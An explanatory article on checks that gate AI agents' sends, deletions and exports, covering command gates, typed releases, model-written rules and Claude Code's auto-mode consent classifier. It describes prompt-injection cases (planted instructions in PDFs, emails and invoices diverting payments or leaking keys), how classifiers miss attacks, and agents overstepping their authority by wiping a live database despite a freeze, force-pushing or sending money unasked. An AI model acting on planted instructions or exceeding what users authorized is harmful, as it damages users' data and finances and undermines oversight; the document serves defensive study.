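# Evidence and authorization checks before AI agents send, delete or export data

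## What is checked before an agent sends, deletes or exports data

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and payment services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of fetching information.

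A write action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, deleting a record or changing a setting. An export is a write action that sends data to a place or person outside the boundary that held it. The sink is the service that makes the action take effect, such as the mail server, database or file store. A principal is a person or organization on whose authority the agent acts. An agent often has more than one principal. For example, a customer-service agent works for both the user in the chat and the company that deployed it, and company policy may forbid what the user wants.

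An action gate is a component that receives a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks for confirmation before it runs. Permission prompts, policy engines and approval queues are all action gates. Their designers disagree about what is sufficient reason to allow an action.

### From text to tool call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a tool call in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its arguments. The model returns structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application's own code runs the function with those arguments, sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. In one of the guide's code samples, a call to send an email contains a recipient and a body, and the application passes both directly to the mail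 function.

A model's tool call changes nothing until the application's code executes it, so the checks belong between those two steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) names the phases propose, decide and execute. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

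Common software for building agents leaves developers to add their own checks on the values inside a tool call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Each limits which tools the model can call, but none, by default, checks the values inside a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default settings did not block a scripted call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only defaults. Developers can add the missing check, but only if they know it is missing.

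Surapani and colleagues identify six places where a gate can sit: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system's sandbox, and at the service that holds the data. A gate close to the model has access to the conversation and the task, but a program that reaches the tool by another route bypasses it. A gate at the service that holds the data is much harder to bypass, but that service often receives only a credential and a request, with no record of why the request was made.

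### Who is asking, what they may do, and whether the facts hold

In a hypothetical case, a person using a company's support chat says she is the account manager for customer 4417 and asks the support agent to export the customer's records to an outside auditor, then delete the account. The agent runs on a service account with permission to read, export and delete, because support work sometimes requires each of these. It drafts a well-formed call for the export and another for the deletion.

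*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of the person, or other outside agent, who makes a request. A service account's credential authenticates the AI agent but does not identify the person at the keyboard.

Authorization determines what an account manager may do, such as whether she can send records outside the company or delete an account without a colleague's agreement, and it depends on company policy. Surapani and colleagues note that people often confuse authentication with authorization, and that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

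Evidence is a separate check on whether the facts behind a particular request are right. A genuine account manager who is allowed to export data may have the wrong address for the auditor, or may be relying on a contract that ended last year. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists four tests for a request: whether the software can interpret its fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this actor may request this effect, and whether a person accepted exactly this effect. A call to delete account 4417 passes the first two tests simply because the account number is real.

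For the whole request to be in order, at least these facts would have to hold:

| Fact | Kind of question | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the chat is the employee she says she is | Authentication | Company sign-on session |
| She manages customer 4417's account today | Evidence | Current assignment in the customer database |
| An account manager may export records outside the company | Authorization | Export policy |
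| An account manager may delete an account, alone or with a second approver | Authorization | Deletion policy |
| The auditor has a current engagement, and the address belongs to the auditor | Evidence | Engagement letter, supplier register |
| The engagement covers the records in the export and the export contains no others | Evidence | Scope clause of the letter, list of exported fields |
| The customer has asked to close the account, or the company has another valid ground | Evidence | Closure request |
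| No legal hold or retention rule protects the records | Evidence | Legal-hold register, retention schedule |
| The auditor has received the complete export before the deletion starts | Evidence | Delivery receipt |

She claims a few of these in her message without proving any of them. An audit is also usually a reason to keep records, so the two parts of her request are hard to reconcile.

So far she has offered claimed authority, which is an unchecked statement from a user, a document or another agent that someone may take an action. Verified authority is permission that the system or person entitled to grant it has confirmed through a channel the agent cannot write to. A claim's verification status is a label showing whether anyone has checked it and, if so, who. An evidence reference is a pointer to a record that supports the action, such as the closure request's number or the engagement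 letter's version.

If the company approves the export, the recorded permission is a grant, which can expire and which the company can revoke. The grant depends on premises, which are facts such as the version of the letter that the approver read. Binding is the match between the action the approver accepted and the action about to run, so a call with a different address does not match. The authorization state is what the authoritative systems show at a given moment about who may do what. It can change between the gate's check and the action.

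Provenance, the record of which sources influenced a value or a decision, matters because most of what an agent reads can inform its actions but not authorize them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that must send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy Bob as well. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory entry fills in a choice the user already permitted, whereas copying Bob would widen the permission, which a document cannot authorize. *AIRGuard* (2026) applies this distinction in a gate that labels each resource with its origin and rejects any authority that traces back to a web page or a tool's output. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) distinguishes between tools. A user-confirmation step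 or a verification tool can set a fact that authorizes an action, but a tool that only copies or summarizes outside content cannot.

### Why a valid credential settles so little

An ordinary access check compares a credential with a list of permissions. For customer 4417, the export and the deletion both pass because the service account is allowed to do both. They would also pass if the woman had asked the agent to close a support ticket and the model had misread her request, or if she had never written and the instruction came from a stranger's email that the agent opened while sorting an inbox. The agent can make exactly the same two calls in all three cases.

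The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

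Every component had followed its rules. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He favoured capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorize its use. The compiler would then have written its debugging output only through a capability that the user supplied, without using its own licence.

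An agent is a deputy that takes instructions from more sources than Hardy's compiler did. Surapani and colleagues trace one example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains instructions to make a payment or forward data. The agent passes these instructions to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the original task's read-only limit. The final tool receives a valid credential and executes the write. An agent typically receives the user's instructions and the stranger's email in a single stream of text, whereas Hardy's compiler received the file name separately.

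Gate designers still rely on two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out. Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means checking each call with its actual values instead of getting consent once at the start of the session. Under least privilege, every program and user must operate with only the privileges the job needs, so the support agent would lose the right to alter payment details, for example.

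Complete mediation and least privilege both help, but they are not enough. Complete mediation requires a check on every request but doesn't specify what the request must match, so a gate that checks only the credential can still let every bad call through. Least privilege can't remove a dangerous permission that the job requires. Agents also add a problem that didn't arise in 1975. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent chooses its own plan, and that sending records to a hosted analysis service takes more permissions than processing them locally. If the agent chooses the hosted service, limiting its permissions to what that plan needs doesn't make the plan less intrusive.

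Restrictions can also be lost before they reach the sink. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid, and nothing in it prevents the agent from sending the same summary to Bob.

Written instructions to the model do not make up for missing access controls. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 incident at the company SaaStr, whose agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The change wiped records for about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although a restore later worked. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's credential still gave it access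 to both the test and live systems.

### Allow, ask or block

The gate can allow an action, block it, or hold it for confirmation. Some systems have more options. For example, version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software-security organization, has five possible decisions, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026).

A gate can let through an unauthorized action (a missed action) or stop an authorized one (a false block). The rate of one error means little without the other, because a gate could avoid all missed actions by blocking everything, or all false blocks by allowing everything. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to measure false blocks, the burden on users and delay alongside the attacks prevented. Mellafe Zuvic reports that a prototype gate blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to show that false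 blocks are rare. A gate that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in four would still allow all ten about 6% of the time, assuming the calls were independent.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless there is a reason to permit it, partly because a mechanism that wrongly refuses access soon draws complaints, while one that wrongly permits it may go unnoticed in normal use. An operator who adjusts a gate based on complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

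The harm from a bad action that a check misses depends on whether anyone can undo it. In UT Austin's slides, which rank actions by their effects, reading can be automatic, an email to an outsider needs a person's approval of the exact message, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. A backup might restore customer 4417's account, but no one can take back records that have reached the wrong auditor.

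Some harm can occur without either error. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which prevents forbidden actions, from overall safety, which would prevent all harmful outcomes. If every fact in the table holds and the auditor later leaks the records, the gate's decision was still correct, and the log should let an investigator confirm this. Because a log entry may contain the customer's data, the company may redact it, removing the sensitive content or making it unreadable while keeping the entry.

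There are three main views on how to decide whether an agent's action may proceed. One is that ordinary code should decide, and allow an action only when verified records authorize it, as in Bhattarai and Vu's design. Another, which underlies the judge model in *ToolFence* (2026), is that a model can determine from the user's request and its context whether the user asked for the action. The third, in UT Austin's slides, is that a person should confirm each consequential action, in its exact form, before it runs.

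## The view that only verified records can authorize an action

Some argue that ordinary code, not the model, should decide whether an action is authorized, because the model receives its instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks where each part came from. An attacker can type even a label such as "system message".

Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. A vulnerable site pasted whatever a visitor typed into its database commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Word filters caught some attacks, but parameterized queries fixed the flaw by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never has to distinguish between them.

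They also give a general result, though they only sketch the proof. If a system decides whether to treat text as an instruction using only the text's content and the model's own computation, an attacker could write some text that has a nonzero chance of passing as a trusted instruction. The result doesn't quantify that chance, so it would hold even for a filter that fails once in a billion attempts. How much this matters depends on the stakes, since one successful attack may be enough to leak a company's credentials. The result also applies when a second model checks the first, if both read the same text.

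*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for rules that exist only in a prompt. The paper recommends such rules for guiding a model, and a hard mechanism wherever the policy is definite enough for code to apply it.

### The command-gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu's hard mechanism is a command gate based on what they call a finite action calculus, F = (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite list of action types, T gives the types of their parameters, and P is a set of policy conditions. The function σ takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny.

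In the propose phase, the model picks an action from the list A and fills in the parameters. For customer 4417, the list might contain ExportRecords and DeleteAccount. In the decide phase, a policy checker that contains no language model computes the decision σ, using context such as the user's identity, the scope of the session and the labels on the data. A trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call only if the decision is "allow", and the model never writes a raw call to a privileged tool.

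The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, that it runs outside any language model, and that every action passes through it. If these conditions hold, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is not in A or that σ denies.

This guarantee follows almost directly from the conditions. It is useful because the conditions don't depend on how well the model is trained or how clever the attacker is, so it still holds if an operator switches to a worse model. In one of Bhattarai and Vu's examples, hidden text in a PDF tells an agent to email out a private login key. The model may well propose the email, but the gate denies it because the key is labeled confidential and no authorized step has removed that label.

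The theorem doesn't guarantee that σ encodes the right policy or that the context it receives is true, and it doesn't cover harm from an action that σ allows. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves a similar result for its own gate and also warns that the proof is relative to the encoded policy and is "not a claim that the encoded policy is complete." Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for a working system, including no executed violations, fewer than 5% false blocks and less than a 10% fall in task success, but they report no experiment.

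Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested simple gates of this kind in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the booking tools execute any well-formed call, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers then wrote four gates that read the booking record before a change goes through. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and the gain was nearly the same in a repeat with three times as many runs.

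In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Gated agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and ungated agents in at most one of 16. Eligibility depended on the booking record, so the gate didn't have to check whether the customer was lying. Verified records work best in cases like this, where the deciding fact is already in a database and the person making the claim can't edit it.

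### A permitted tool is not a permitted call

Many agents already use ordinary code to check calls, but it checks too little. Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that, by default, common frameworks do not check the values inside a call. Mellafe Zuvic separates capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can use, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a specific call, with its specific values, may run for this principal in this session. A schema can reject a malformed account number but will usually accept an attacker's, because it is well formed.

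ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's prototype, adds the missing check in a fixed order:

1. The tool must appear in the policy.
2. Each restricted argument, such as a payout account, must match an approved value.
3. Any payment must be a finite number within a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that prevents the same action from running twice.
5. Anything that fails a check, or causes an error, is a denial.

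ScopeGate stopped all 48 hand-built attempts to get around it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the gate's reasons for refusal and could try again. But an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that can pass a carelessly written check against the ceiling. Such mistakes are easier to find and fix in deterministic code because it repeats them every time.

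*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Each permission pairs a type of effect with a test on the arguments, so that permission to write files covers only paths inside a given directory. Only the software around the model holds these permissions.

A fixed list of approved values works well for a merchant with one payout account, but less well for customer 4417, whose auditor may differ from every other customer's and may change from year to year. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from finding such details in documents, so a gate needs a way to accept a value from a document without letting the document's contents determine the agent's action.

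### How a value from a document can reach a protected field

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a way to do this, called CXI for short. It uses five terms:

- **Trusted state (T)** includes the user's objective, the policy and the approval records.
- **Writable context (W)** is anything an attacker could write or influence, such as emails, web pages, logs and tool outputs.
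- **Protected fields (X)** are the parts of a call that select, authorize or shape its effect, such as the tool, the recipient and the approval status.
- **A typed release (D)** is a value that trusted code has taken from writable context, checked, and cleared for one particular field.
- **Opaque data (O)** is text that the agent may copy as evidence but that carries no authority.

The central rule is that writable context may not reach a protected field except through an authorized release:

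W ↛ X unless W → D → X

This rule prevents a failure that Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which a value that should serve only as evidence is used to choose, approve or trigger an action.

His running example is a CI log, the output of the automated tests that run when a programmer changes code. An attacker may be able to put text into that log. Suppose the log contains the path of a file that failed a test, along with the word "approved". A coding agent needs the path to fix the fault. Trusted code checks that the path exists in the current copy of the repository and issues a release for the file-path field. The release is valid only for that field, so the same path can't be used in a shell command or to select which tests to run.

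The word "approved" in a log does not authorize a release, because the approval field accepts only a reference that trusted code has matched to a real approval record. The agent can still quote the whole log line in a comment as opaque data. If a bot later reads the comment and can act on it, the text counts as writable context again.

CXI tracks what influenced a choice as well as where the characters came from. If text in the log leads a model to call a database tool, CXI treats the choice of tool as coming from the log, even though the tool's name matches a trusted list. This is hard to enforce inside a single prompt. With an open-weight model, which the operator can run on its own machines, CXI can generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted state and the releases valid for that field. With a model behind a company's API, the operator can restrict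 and record what goes into each request, but can't inspect what happens inside the provider's system.

A call then passes through six steps:

1. The gate puts the proposed action into a standard form, the action manifest, which also records details such as the principal and the policy version.
2. It checks every protected field. Each influence on the field must be permissible, and at least one source must authorize the actual value.
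3. It checks the effect of any content that the sink will interpret, such as a code patch or a database command, against the exact effect that a validator authorized.
4. It checks for permission to make this call at this moment, including any limit on retries.
5. It spends that permission in a ledger, so that the agent can't use it twice, and receives a lease in return.
6. It executes the action with the lease, through the controlled route to the sink.

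Changing the action after the checks alters the manifest and stops the call. This is relevant to whether an approval is still valid when the action runs.

In the export for customer 4417, the recipient is a protected field. Santos-Grueiro treats the user's objective as trusted state, which is reasonable for an employee who has signed in to her own assistant, but not for a support chat where nobody has established who is typing. A careful policy would therefore treat both the woman's message and an engagement letter that arrived by email as writable context.

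The agent may still propose the address in her message. Trusted code would look up the auditor's current engagement in the supplier register and compare the address listed there with the proposed one. If they match, the code issues a release for the recipient field of this export. The release doesn't authorize the choice of records to send or show that anyone approved the export. If the addresses differ, the code blocks the call, even if the woman is who she says she is and the auditor changed its address last week.

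The supplier register can serve as a verified record only if the agent can't write to it. If the support agent can also update supplier contacts, an attacker could have it change the register and then export the records. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy, including its lists of verified values, come from a model's output at any stage.

### What "no escapes" measures

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and email while exposed to text planted to divert them. The test covered 720 episodes and 1,739 model calls under six conditions. Agents completed the task safely in 199 episodes across all six conditions, so that total isn't CXI's own success rate. The conditions that used the full gate produced 204 leases, and Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, which are fields, effects or calls that reach a sink without the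 authority they need.

In the second test, coding agents worked on software repositories in 400 episodes. They completed 231 safely, again with no observed escapes. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, 61 produced readable output but were not authorized to carry out the effect, and 35 were authorized and ran but did not complete the task.

In a separate test that offered models a choice between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, open-weight models proposed the unauthorized one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, so the zeros don't mean that the models avoided unauthorized actions on their own. In a set of 192 cases, checking only the format of calls let unauthorized values through every time, while CXI let none through.

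Still, the number of escapes depends on the policy, because each test case fixes in advance which fields are protected. If a policy wrongly marked a field as harmless, an attacker's value in that field would probably not be counted. Santos-Grueiro's first audit of his own policies, which covered 24 sinks and 149 fields, found 18 gaps, nine of them severe. The gaps included accepting approvals given in ordinary language and failing to protect content that could change a system's behaviour. He fixed them, but cautions that policies written by other people would need their own review.

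The validators must also be correct. CXI guarantees that the effect that runs is the one a validator authorized. If the validator for code patches overlooks a dangerous kind of change, the gate will let it through.

The third dependency is mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. A support agent that can also run shell commands or make general web requests might send out customer 4417's records without calling the export tool. The guarantee covers only the routes that pass through the gate, and whoever sets up the agent's computer and network access is responsible for finding the others.

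More test runs would not settle any of this. By subtraction, 266 of the repository episodes ended in an authorized change. If these were independent trials, there could be no escapes among them even with a true escape rate of about 1%. A gap in the policy is worse, because it can go unnoticed until someone finds it, and the policy can then fail every time.

The incomplete episodes give only a rough idea of how many legitimate tasks the gate prevents agents from completing. The 61 without authorization, about 15% of the total, seem the clearest examples, but some of those refusals may have been correct. Some of the parsing failures may come from the strict format that CXI requires, and others from the model. Separating these two causes would require a matched run of the same tasks without the gate.

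### Who writes the rules

Most companies' policies are documents written for employees. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into candidate rules, checks the rules with ordinary code, and then enforces them without calling a model again. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the system cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%.

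The checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules the model generated for the airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One policy required agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't work at all.

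Other errors pass a structural check. In a telecoms test, the policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the rule, which blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

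People make this kind of mistake too. Reddy and colleagues checked each of their hand-written gates against the correct solution for each task. The gate on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the gate on baggage changes was right in only two of its 42 blocks.

Yu and colleagues do not meet Mellafe Zuvic's condition, because they let a model draft the rules. This is less dangerous than it would be during a live task, because the model reads the company's own policy rather than a stranger's email. The model can still make errors, and the checks catch only some of them. The system also found no candidate rules in two of the airline policy's eight sections. The 2.6% figure counts only violations of clauses encoded in the researchers' own reference rules, so it excludes breaches of any other clause.

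Some clauses may never become code. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, a gate like theirs works only when the current records and the values in the call are enough to decide whether the action is allowed. Such a gate could enforce a rule that an account needs a closure request before deletion, but not one that allows deletion on "another valid ground", unless someone lists the grounds.

### Requests that leave the details to the agent

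People also ask for things without supplying the values that a gate needs. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The payee's account number appears only in that file, which an attacker might have altered. The rules in *NOMOS* allow payments only to payees whom the user has named or paid before, so they block the genuine payment as well as any payment to the attacker's account.

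How much this costs depends on the work. Yu and colleagues ran the same agent model with and without their gate on all four of AgentDojo's task sets:

| Task set | Attacks that succeeded, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
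| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be chance, but the loss in Slack is not. After a single repair to a Slack rule that had never worked, the number of attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none. The same repair cut completed ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, which leaves the agent of little use. The researchers attribute the differences in loss to how often a legitimate task requires the agent to act on a person, channel or link that it found by reading.

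A typed release would allow some of these tasks to go ahead. If the company keeps a register of suppliers, trusted code can compare the account number on the bill with the one in the register and approve the payment if they match. A new supplier isn't in the register, so the gate has to refuse its first bill or pass it to someone who can check.

A model can also write narrower rules for each task. In *Sapien* (2026), a model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a policy before the agent starts work. Ordinary code then checks every call against that policy. *ToolFence* also fixes its permissions before the agent starts, but asks a model to judge any request for a capability those permissions don't address. In both designs, code enforces the rules and a model helps determine them.

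Yu and colleagues tested an earlier system of this type, Progent, on the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% without a defence. The 16 attacks that still succeeded all came from four tasks in which the user hadn't given the recipient's account number, so a policy written from the request alone couldn't require a specific one.

### Actions that pass every check and are still wrong

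Yu and colleagues' gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account in the banking tests, but in eight of 288 attack runs, the agent responded to planted instructions by sending money to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 in the simulation. The agent sent $40,000 of that in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

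In a travel task, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address she had supplied for another purpose. The gate allowed the message because the policy only prohibited sending such details to addresses she hadn't named.

The same thing could happen with customer 4417. The auditor's address may match the register while the agent exports seven years of records for an engagement that covers one year. A company can add a rule against this if it keeps the scope of each engagement in a form that code can read, and it can add more rules as it discovers new mistakes. For the diverted payments, Yu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a rule that ties each payment to a request for it. Code could apply such a rule only after something had turned the user's message into a record of what she asked for.

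## The view that a model can judge whether the user consented

The main reason to put a second model in the gate is that a language model can turn a user's message into a record of what she asked for. People make requests in ordinary language and expect the reader to fill in the gaps, so what a user has authorized depends on her wording, what she said earlier and what the agent now proposes to do.

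No list of rules can cover every combination of command and task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that deleting the same files can be the purpose of one task and harmful in another, so a rule based only on the command will be wrong in one of them. Yu and colleagues found in their workplace chat tests that strict rules can also leave an agent able to do very little.

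The rules that users write tend to be too loose. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the agent's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. Users also approve more than nine in ten of the prompts they see.

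Many harmful actions involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log, in which agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run changes against a live database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. A gate has to compare the action with the user's request to recognize an overeager action, and a model can read both.

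Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge whether the user consented. It launched on 24 March 2026, as the software blogger Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and a later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Three tiers and a two-stage classifier

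Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would allow almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because a programmer can inspect them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and work that the agent hands to another agent.

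The classifier is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Its first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls clear the first stage and skip this slower reasoning. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, stop the agent and bring in a person.

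The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to justify a bad call, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It doesn't see tool results either, because they are the main route for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

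Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It performed worse on overeager actions when it also received explanations and tool results. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions the user had plainly requested.

Bhattarai and Vu's objection to using one model to check another applies when both read the same text. Hiding tool results from this classifier partly answers the objection, because the classifier never reads the stranger's email. But an attacker's words can still reach it inside the values of a tool call.

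When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's session, so an unauthorized task can look authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

### Consent to a goal and consent to an action

The classifier's central rule is that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it, even if it serves the user's goal.

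In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block this command, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

In another case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but the agent had guessed which job to cancel, and that job might have belonged to someone else. The classifier should block this deletion as well.

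The rule would also help with customer 4417. If the woman in the support chat had only asked the agent to "get the auditor what they need", she wouldn't have authorized it to choose seven years of records and an address. But if she names the records, the recipient and the deletion, her message satisfies the rule even if she is not the account manager. This gap matters less in Claude Code, where the user is usually a programmer working on her own project.

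### Where the misses come from

Anthropic developed the classifier, assembled the test sets and published the results itself. The March 2026 figures cover both kinds of error:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed actions | 6.6% | 17% |
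| Synthetic data exports | 1,000 | Missed actions | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The second stage causes most of the misses. It reviews only the calls that the first stage has flagged, so it can release a dangerous call but can't catch a new one. Its reasoning removes nearly all the false blocks but also releases some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The first stage had therefore flagged about three in five of the real dangerous actions that eventually got through.

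In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted consent that did not cover the action. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one.

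A longer list of dangerous commands would not fix these misses, because the classifier had already identified the danger. It failed to check whether the user's request covered everything the action would affect. When the user asked to tidy a pull request, the classifier treated that as permission to force-push it, because both actions concerned the same work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

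Errors of this kind should be more common when users write vaguely. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the extent or the risk open. The prompts led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

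Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to project files, which fell under the second tier. Agents sometimes edited a file to get the effect of a command that was unavailable. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the others. It therefore blocked bad actions (29.7%) about as often as good ones.

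Ji and colleagues say that their workload is fundamentally different from Anthropic's, so the result doesn't contradict the 17%. The result is still a serious problem for this view, because a gate most needs a judge of consent when a request is vague.

### What the classifier can't see

Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier, so the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. The search may have returned a single job registered to the user, which would make cancelling it right, but the classifier can't see that result. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection.

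The text of a command may not reveal its effect either. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous coding tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request and the same command, differing only in the code that the command ran. A model that read the whole conversation but had no evidence of the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When the researchers first ran each command in an isolated copy and gave the model a report of what had changed, false blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%.

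In the same tests, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when the researchers replaced its classifier with their own system. The tests used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so these figures do not measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. But they suggest that a judge needs evidence of what an action will do as well as the surrounding text.

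Trial runs suit deletions better than exports, because code can't undo an export. Wu and colleagues therefore cut off the network during the trial, and the model is given only a record of where the command tried to connect. For customer 4417, a trial could show where the agent would send the records, but not whether that address belongs to the auditor.

### Changes in August and October 2026

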